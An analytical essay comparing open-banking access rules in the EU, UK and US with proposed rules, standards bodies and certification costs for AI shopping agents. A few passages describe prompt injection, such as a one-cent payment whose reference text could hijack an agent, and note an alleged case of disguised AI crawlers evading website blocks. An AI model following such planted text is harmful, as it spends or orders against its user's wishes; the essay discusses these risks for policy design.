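
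### How banks obstructed licensed firms

A bank that couldn't refuse a third-party firm access could still discourage customers from using it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national regulators, listed unlawful obstacles in June 2020. A bank may not, for example, add login steps or ask for information that it doesn't require when customers use its own service. *An obstacle-free redirection-based customer journey*, guidance from the Dutch central bank (DNB), also mentions needless delay and "unclear or discouraging language".

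Each of these has an obvious equivalent for a shop that has to admit outside agents:

| Obstacle at a bank | Possible equivalent at a grocer |
|---|---|
| Two full logins for a payment that needs less in the bank's own app | Fresh approval for each item an outside agent adds to the basket |
| The customer has to type in her account number by hand | The user has to re-enter a delivery address the grocer already has |
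| A warning that discourages her from continuing | A popup suggesting that her agent is dangerous, with no evidence |
| An interface that fails more often than the bank's website | An API that often reports goods as unavailable when the website sells them |

The obstacles persisted after the European Banking Authority (EBA) declared them illegal. In February 2021, the EBA's *Opinion on supervisory actions for removal of obstacles to account access* found that many banks had removed them but some had not. It told national regulators to act by 30 April and to set those banks a deadline. Banks that missed the deadline could be fined or lose their exemption from the fallback.

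Three years after PSD2 took effect, some licensed firms still couldn't get the access the law entitled them to, even though every country had a specialist regulator. Under the US bill, the Federal Trade Commission would start with less experience of the companies it had to supervise than those regulators had.

In some disputes between banks and payment firms, neither side is clearly in the wrong. Chambers' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* describes customers who logged in to their bank with two factors and could then pay with only one more, because the bank reused one from the login. Customers who paid through an outside firm that redirected them to the bank had to use both factors twice. Payment firms complained that this gave customers a worse experience. A bank might reply that the two ways of paying carry different risks. The dispute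 over this one extra step reached the EBA in 2025, seven years after PSD2 came into force.

The law can also require repeated logins. PSD2's technical rules originally made customers authenticate again with their bank every 90 days to keep a budgeting app connected. The EU later extended this to 180 days. The UK instead let the app ask the customer every 90 days whether she still consented, with no new bank login. A user whose agent places a weekly grocery order would probably prefer the UK version, since it still reminds her of permissions she has forgotten.

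### What the EU's replacement rules change

The EU has agreed to replace PSD2 with a third directive, which mainly covers licensing, and a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to PwC's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026), the new rules make dedicated interfaces mandatory and require banks to give outside firms the same data that customers see. They also list obstacles that banks may not put in those firms' way. The list is deliberately not exhaustive, so a bank can't get around the rules by inventing a new obstacle.

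Customers will get a dashboard that shows which firms have access to their accounts and lets them cancel that access. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023) says the dashboard is meant to increase trust. It also says that even good APIs sometimes break down, so firms still need temporary access by another route. A similar dashboard would suit someone whose agent has permissions at several shops, though each shop's dashboard would show only the permissions for that shop. The bank will also control the screen where customers cancel its rivals' access, and could use discouraging language there too.

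The European Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Most of it applies 21 months after it enters into force, which Clifford Chance expected to be in the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). PSD2 therefore still governs banks in late 2026. The new rules will be the first to list the obstacles in the law itself, and they will apply about eight years after the EBA listed them.

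### Screen scraping and the American rule

Open banking developed in the United States without any requirement that third parties hold a licence or that banks give them access. A customer gave a budgeting app her bank username and password, and the app, or an intermediary called a data aggregator, logged in as her and copied the data from the page. This practice, called screen scraping, has the same faults as an AI agent logging in with its user's password.

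Many banks have since moved to APIs through private agreements with aggregators such as Plaid. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* attributes this to customer demand and the wish to eliminate insecure methods. Scraping gave banks a reason to negotiate, because without an agreement customers would keep handing over their passwords.

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to electronic information about their accounts. In October 2024 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, used it to require banks to build interfaces that give "authorized third parties" balances, transactions and the details needed to start a payment. Banks couldn't charge for this and could refuse access on security grounds only in narrow circumstances.

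Under the rule, a third party had to obtain the customer's consent and certify that it would follow limits on how it used her data, but it didn't need a licence or a regulator's prior approval. This left banks to do much of the security checking, with little freedom to act on what they found. European banks have less reason to complain about this because a regulator has already examined the third party.

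Two banking groups and a Kentucky bank sued on the day the CFPB finalised its open banking rule. After the change of administration, the agency agreed with them and asked the court to strike the rule down, then decided in July 2025 to rewrite it instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that lobbying by financial technology companies, alarmed by banks' plans to charge large access fees, may have prompted the decision to rewrite the rule.

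### Who counts as a customer's representative?

In October 2025 a federal judge barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finishes the rewrite. The Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) relies partly on the meaning of "representative" in the law, which defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for her. The financial technology industry argued that a representative is anyone who acts on another's behalf. The judge thought the word should be read as similar to "agent" and "trustee", both of whom owe a duty of loyalty. A commercial app that deals with its customers at arm's length probably doesn't qualify.

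If this reasoning were applied to AI agents, the providers of four leading chatbots might fail the same test, because Greenwood found no duty of loyalty in their terms. A provider that accepted such a duty would have a better claim to act as the customer. Access would then depend on accepting the duty, which would give providers a commercial reason to do so.

The judge also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider the combined security risk of several provisions, though each might be defensible on its own. The rule required banks to share payment details, left them to police third parties, limited their ability to refuse access and didn't ban screen scraping.

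But this was a preliminary ruling, and only an industry group defended the rule because the agency had already stopped supporting it. An appeal is on hold. The order binds only the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that state attorneys general might argue that they can still enforce the rule, although the judge's opinion also refers to postponing its effective date.

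### When banks charge for access

In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase told financial technology companies that they would have to pay for customer data, according to reporting cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The payments company Stripe objected that the fees would violate both the statute and the existing rule, according to PYMNTS's *Data Privacy and Access Emerge as Flashpoints in Open Banking Debate*. By November, the bank had signed paid agreements with the aggregators that made more than 95% of the requests it received, CNBC reported.

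The bank had reason to complain about the traffic. According to a memo that CNBC obtained, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests to its systems in June 2025, and customers' own activity prompted only 13% of them. Most of the rest presumably came from apps refreshing data in the background. Shopping agents that check prices all day could create the same kind of load.

The 2024 rule banned fees because banks have an incentive to use them to restrict access, and because nobody had offered the CFPB a workable definition of a "reasonable" fee. The judge noted the CFPB's own estimate that compliance would cost banks up to $47 million a year. That is small for an industry of this size, though the costs may be harder for small banks to bear.

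The CFPB now seems to favour a compromise in which banks must answer a certain number of requests for free and may charge for more. With an allowance of 100 requests a month, for example, an app that refreshed four times a day would pay for about 20 of its 120 requests, while one that checked only when the customer opened it would probably pay nothing. This seems a sensible model for agents, since it discourages waste without charging for ordinary use. However, someone must still set the allowance and the price, and a platform that controlled both could make the allowance tiny.

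The CFPB sent its open banking proposal for White House review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees. New York legislators have proposed their own version, with free access and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would protect screen scraping as a lawful alternative to APIs unless the customer opted out.

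| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a firm is fit? | A national regulator | The Financial Conduct Authority | No one in advance; the 2024 rule relied on the firm's own certification |
| How does the bank recognise it? | Certificate | Certificate and central directory | Private agreement, or not at all if it scrapes |
| Can the bank charge for basic access? | No | No | Banned by the frozen rule, but JPMorgan Chase does |
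| Position in late 2026 | PSD2 applies, replacement expected in 2028 | Scheme running; a 2025 law allows a permanent framework | Rule on the books, but the CFPB can't enforce it |

### Where agents differ from licensed payment firms

Banking actions were easier to standardise than shopping actions will be. Outside firms mostly want to read an account or start a payment, and those actions mean much the same at every bank. Even so, the UK needed a dedicated body and several years to standardise them. A grocery agent may have to choose substitutes, book a delivery slot and return a broken jar, and an agent on an airline's site would have different tasks. Regulators could probably standardise ordering and cancelling, but they would struggle to specify everything an agent might reasonably need to do.

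A licence also suits ordinary software better than a language model. The regulator examines the company, its managers and its security procedures, and assumes that its product will keep behaving in roughly the same way. A budgeting app treats the text in a transaction record as data, but an AI agent might follow it as an instruction. Anyone could try to manipulate the agent by sending the customer one cent with a message in the payment reference, even if the agent's provider is solvent and well run. A licence for agent providers would therefore have to be combined with attack tests of the agent itself, repeated when the agent changes.

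Strong authentication would stop some of these attacks, because the bank shows the customer the amount and the recipient. It wouldn't catch the planted jar of vitamins, because the payment would still go to her usual grocer for a plausible amount. Much of the agent's appeal is also that it can shop while she is asleep, which it can't do if she has to approve every payment at her bank.

Under UK open banking's variable recurring payments, a customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and for each month. A licensed firm can then make payments within those limits without asking again, and the customer's bank refuses any that exceed them. Payment companies are designing similar signed mandates for agents, but banks already enforce the limits on variable recurring payments. Nine banks have had to offer these payments since 2022, but only for moving money between a customer's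 own accounts. Payments to shops need commercial agreements, and progress on those has been slow, partly because banks want to be paid and someone has to cover disputed purchases.

Licensed payment firms also have fewer opportunities than shopping agents to act against a customer's interests. A payment firm sends the customer's money to a recipient she has chosen, and PSD2 forbids it from using her data for anything except the service she requested. A shopping agent may choose the recipient itself, so a licence like the European one wouldn't stop it from favouring the shop that pays its provider the largest commission.

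## Who writes the technical standards, and who can afford to meet them?

UK open banking got its common standards because the competition authority ordered nine banks to pay for them. No authority has given such an order for AI agents. Technology and payment companies are writing the standards instead, mostly in organisations they fund, and some of these companies also run platforms that agent developers want their agents to access.

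### The main standards bodies

Several protocols (rules for how programs exchange messages) are competing for adoption. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for a winner because there probably won't be one. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a February panel where Google promoted a protocol for communication between agents, OpenAI one for purchases, and Anthropic the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

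The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. A grocer could use it to publish a list of functions, such as searching for products or placing an order, and any agent that supports MCP could call them. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes MCP's July 2026 release as its largest revision so far. The release makes agents check which login server sent a reply, which blocks attacks that rely on an agent mistaking one server for another. It also lets any of a store's servers handle any request, so a small shop can use ordinary web hosting. Developers get at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed, which protects companies that can't afford to rewrite their software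 quickly.

The FIDO Alliance has one working group on how users delegate tasks to agents and another on payments. In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, described FIDO's work on agent credentials as "still in early phases".

Two older bodies cover the web itself. The IETF is developing Web Bot Auth, which uses signed requests, and WIMSE, which gives programs identities that work across several companies' systems. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), engineers from Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP, which would let a web page list actions that an agent in the browser may call. That could give websites some of the fine control that APIs already offer. However, the proposal belongs to a W3C community group, which can publish reports but not official W3C standards.

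NIST mostly brings companies together and publishes voluntary guidance. None of the four 2026 publications described here is a test that an agent could pass or fail. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises support for industry-led standards, help for open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include. The agency published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

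At the February panel, the acting director of the NIST centre behind the initiative compared its approach to brake lights, which he said are red because the industry agreed on the colour with NIST's help, not because the government required it. US regulations do require red brake lights, so his example also shows that an industry's choice can become law. The same could happen with agents, since the AI AGENT Act would have NIST develop technical standards.

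The centre's neutrality is open to question, though. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That would make it an awkward judge of, for example, whether Europe has treated Google fairly.

### Who votes, and what it costs

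The bodies make decisions in very different ways. The industry groups' fees and voting rights below come from FIDO Alliance's *Become a Member*, the Agentic AI Foundation's membership page and the Model Context Protocol's governance rules.

| Body | Who decides | Cost of taking part | Patent terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Agency staff, after public comment | Free | Its guidance is free to use |
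| FIDO Alliance | Board and Sponsor members vote in working groups, and only Board members chair them | $3,250 or $18,000 for Associates, who can't join working groups; a vote needs a higher tier | Members get a royalty-free licence to finished specifications |
| Agentic AI Foundation | A board with a seat for each Platinum member and an elected seat for Gold members | $10,000 to $370,000 for companies new to the Linux Foundation; free for approved non-profits, without a vote | Set by each project |
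| Model Context Protocol | Individual maintainers, with a veto for the two lead maintainers | Free | Apache 2.0, which includes a patent licence from contributors |
| IETF | "Rough consensus", as judged by working-group chairs, with no formal vote | Free by mailing list | Participants must disclose patents they know about, but need not license them for free |
| W3C | Members approve standards, and anyone can join a community group | Free for community groups, dues for members | Royalty-free for finished standards |

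A royalty-free licence may not cover everything a developer needs. The FIDO Alliance (2015) membership agreement, for example, excludes from members' patent promises underlying technologies and other bodies' standards that a specification merely refers to. FIDO has since changed its patent policy, but agent standards borrow heavily from one another, so a developer would have to check the terms for each layer.

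FIDO's voting rules also favour companies that attend. The 2015 agreement defines a simple majority as more than half of the votes cast, with more than half of the eligible members present, so just over a quarter of the eligible members can win such a vote.

### Seats and reference products

A company can gain a lot of influence over a standard without being able to veto it, most easily by holding one of a limited number of seats. The Agentic AI Foundation has only eight Platinum places, so a ninth company can't buy the same position at any price. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists the companies that took those places at the launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

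Each Platinum member also has a seat on the technical committee that reviews new projects (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Nalley, who became chair of the foundation's board in February, works for AWS. Amazon also has a vice-chair in FIDO's agent group, according to the FIDO Alliance, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project made an AWS engineer a core maintainer in April.

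Amazon is therefore helping to write the rules for agents while it blocks agents from its own shop. This isn't necessarily bad, because standards work better if the platforms that have to use them help design them. But FIDO's 2015 agreement doesn't oblige members to use the specifications they approve, so Amazon could help design a credential for agents and still refuse every agent that presents one.

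The foundation has some protection against capture by its largest members. Its board controls the budget and chooses new projects, but MCP's maintainers keep full control of the protocol's technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the move. Maintainers serve as individuals, so when an engineer leaves a company, the company doesn't keep the place. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol. The technical committee also records its meetings and lets anyone watch them.

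These rules reduce companies' influence but can't remove it. At least five of MCP's eight lead and core maintainers work for Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI or AWS, and their employers decide how much time they can spend on the protocol. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules.

The membership may also affect which problems get solved first. McCaffrey says the July release makes agents "ready for the Fortune 500". One new feature lets an employer decide centrally which services its employees' agents can use. An employer can register and monitor its own agents, but a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, as NIST pointed out in an August post. Consumer agents are the harder problem, and consumers have no vote in the groups working on it.

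Companies can also gain an advantage by making their product the starting point for a standard. Google and Mastercard supplied the designs from which FIDO is developing its payment standards, and FIDO's payments group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Meunier and Major, who wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, work for Cloudflare and Google. A company whose product already fits the standard has less to change than its rivals, and its engineers understand the design better.

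Starting from a working product is still usually faster than starting from nothing, and rivals can benefit too. OpenAI and Anthropic combined OpenAI's app software with a community project to create MCP Apps, which lets services show forms and other interactive screens inside a chat. Both companies' chatbots now support it. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports an effort to make competing payment protocols work together. If the effort succeeds, whose design came first will matter less.

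### Who keeps the list of trusted agents?

A signature can prove which company an agent comes from, but a store still has to decide which companies to trust. Many stores will probably leave that decision to whoever keeps a list of approved agents.

MCP's developers have considered two ways for agents and services with no prior relationship to identify each other. In the first, the agent's provider publishes a description of the agent at a web address, which becomes the agent's identifier. This costs only the price of a domain name, so volunteer projects can afford it, but so can criminals. In the second, both sides rely on a registry. This gives a service such as a store more reassurance, but lets whoever runs the registry exclude an agent.

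Network-security companies already play this role on much of the web. Cloudflare filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and maintains a list of verified bots that its customers can admit. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks, and took the company off the list. Cloudflare had set up new websites that banned all bots, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. Perplexity replied that it fetched pages at users' request, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

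Cloudflare published its evidence, which is better than blocking an agent secretly, and websites have a legitimate complaint when disguised bots visit them against their wishes. But Cloudflare both set the criteria and judged the evidence. It also has commercial interests, because it sells bot protection and a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers.

Website owners can override Cloudflare's settings, but those who run small shops may never look at them. An agent that isn't on the list could therefore be shut out of thousands of shops without any of their owners having considered it. If a law gives agents a right to appeal against a platform's refusal, it should also cover refusals by the platform's security contractor. Competition may help a little. Akamai, which also sells bot protection, is a Gold member of the foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But if each security company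 keeps its own list, a start-up has to apply to all of them.

### What a test costs

Testing a consumer agent has no established price, but Google's rules for apps that read Gmail offer a comparison. In 2018, Google announced that apps which sent sensitive Gmail data through their own servers would need regular assessments by an outside company. It told developers to expect to pay $15,000 to $75,000 or more, whether or not the app passed. Google had good reason to protect people's email, but some of the apps competed with Gmail. Google later introduced tiers, with cheaper assessments for many apps.

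Some schemes are much cheaper. Under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, a small company pays a few hundred pounds to have an assessor check its answers to a security questionnaire. But a questionnaire can't show whether planted text would hijack an agent.

Suppose an agent assessment costs as much as Google's 2018 estimate, and the provider needs two a year because it replaces its model every six months. The user numbers below are illustrative.

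| | Large laboratory | Ten-person start-up | Person running her own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 | 1 |
| Yearly cost if all platforms accept one certificate | $30,000–$150,000 | $30,000–$150,000 | $30,000–$150,000 |
| Cost per user | 0.3–1.5 cents | $3–$15 | $30,000–$150,000 |
| Yearly cost if ten platforms each require their own test | $300,000–$1.5 million | $300,000–$1.5 million | $300,000–$1.5 million |
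| Cost per user | 3–15 cents | $30–$150 | $300,000–$1.5 million |

A large laboratory would hardly notice these costs. If the start-up spends $1.5 million a year on salaries, one certificate would cost 2–10% of its payroll, and ten separate tests would cost 20–100%. Someone running her own agent could not afford even one assessment.

The true figures could be higher or lower. If automated attacks cost 10 cents each, the 30,000 attempts needed to show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds would cost $3,000. Skilled human attackers cost far more. The table also excludes the provider's own time. If one engineer on $150,000 a year spends two months preparing for an assessment, that adds $25,000. A large laboratory probably has a security team that already does much of this work.

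Influencing the standard costs money too. The start-up could join the Agentic AI Foundation for $10,000 and take part in its working groups. FIDO's cheapest membership costs $3,250, but it doesn't let the start-up into the groups writing the agent standards. Joining an IETF mailing list is free, but following the discussion takes an engineer's time, which a company with ten employees may not be able to spare.

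### Agents with no company behind them

Some agents have no provider in the usual sense. Volunteers may write the software, and a user may download it, change it and run it on her own computer with a model of her choice. There is then no company to report incidents, buy insurance or sign a contract. The EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

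A standard can still require quite a lot of such an agent. Anyone can test whether a published version can be hijacked and whether it deletes data it no longer needs. The store and the bank can enforce spending limits even if the user has modified the agent. NIST's August post recommends running local agents in a sandbox that restricts which files and programs they can reach, and warns against giving them the user's own computer account.

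Requirements about the developer's conduct, such as those in Google's Android scheme, work much less well. A volunteer project might keep up with new vulnerabilities for a year and then lose the one person doing it. A standard could instead make the certificate expire unless somebody retests the software, without specifying who. The US National Science Foundation already funds security work on open-source projects, including protocols for agents, and could perhaps pay for some of these tests.

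It is harder to prove that a user is running the version that passed. She could change the software and still report the original version number. A security chip in her computer could sign a statement of which software is running. But stores would then depend on the chip's manufacturer, and she couldn't change her agent without losing access. For a $60 grocery order, a spending limit enforced by her bank is probably enough, and the store doesn't need to know what software she runs. A store or bank has a better case for requiring an unmodified, tested version before a $5,000 transfer.

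Loyalty is less of a concern with these agents in one respect, because no provider earns a commission on the user's purchases. But the agent's model may come from a company with its own interests, and sellers can still influence its choices.

### Which remedies would help?

Free specifications are the cheapest remedy, and most of the bodies here already offer them. Anyone can read and use MCP or an IETF standard without paying. But somebody still has to pay the people who write them, usually a large company with an interest in the result. Free specifications also don't reduce the cost of testing.

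Open test suites would reduce the cost of meeting the standards. Nalley mentions conformance tests for MCP, which check whether software follows the protocol. Developers can run these tests themselves, for example to confirm that an agent rejects a reply from the wrong login server. Publishing the tests works less well for hijacking, because a provider can train its agent to resist the published attacks without making it much safer against new ones. Testers could publish their methods and old attacks while keeping a fresh set secret. But someone has to maintain the secret set, and outsiders have to trust that person not to share it with a favoured company.

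Mutual recognition, under which platforms accept each other's certificates, would save the start-up the most money, cutting its bill by 90% in the example above. However, if one careless assessor approves a dangerous agent, every platform has to admit it. Platforms should therefore be able to suspend an agent when they have evidence against it. A bank could also add tests for risks that a grocer doesn't face, as long as it doesn't repeat tests the agent has already passed.

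Scaling requirements to risk would help small companies and people who run their own agents. Google's Gmail rules did this to some extent by exempting some apps that kept data on the user's own device. Requirements, like a provider's bond, should depend on what an agent can do and how many people use it, not on the size of the company. But any threshold gives providers a reason to stay just below it, for instance by splitting one large payment into several small ones.

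Certification would probably be cheaper and faster with several competing certifiers than with one, and no single certifier could shut an agent out. But providers could pick the most lenient certifier, as they could under the AI AGENT Act.

EMVCo, the card industry's specifications body, recognises independent laboratories to test products but approves the products itself. Laboratories can compete on price and speed without having the final say. A similar arrangement for agents would make leniency less profitable, though a laboratory could still test carelessly. It would also give the approving body a lot of power, so that body would need to be independent of both platforms and agent providers. EMVCo itself would not meet that condition because the card networks own it.

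An overseer could also retest a random sample of certified agents and publish the results for each certifier. If one certifier's agents failed much more often than the others', platforms could stop accepting its certificates. Somebody would have to pay for the retests, and a small certifier might have too few agents for a fair comparison.

Public and consumer representatives could object when a standard suits the companies better than the users, but they currently have little formal power. The FIDO Alliance lists NIST and Germany's cybersecurity agency as government members, which can take part in working groups but can't vote. A non-profit such as Consumer Reports could join the Agentic AI Foundation for free if the foundation approved it, but it wouldn't have a vote either.

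A vote would be of limited use without an engineer who had time to read the drafts. The foundation's technical committee and MCP's core maintainers each meet every two weeks, and the details that matter to users may be hard to find in long technical discussions. The eight Platinum members pay dues of $350,000 each, or $2.8 million in total. The foundation could spend 5% of that, or $140,000, on an engineer chosen by consumer organisations. The companies would have to accept slower decisions and occasionally losing a vote.
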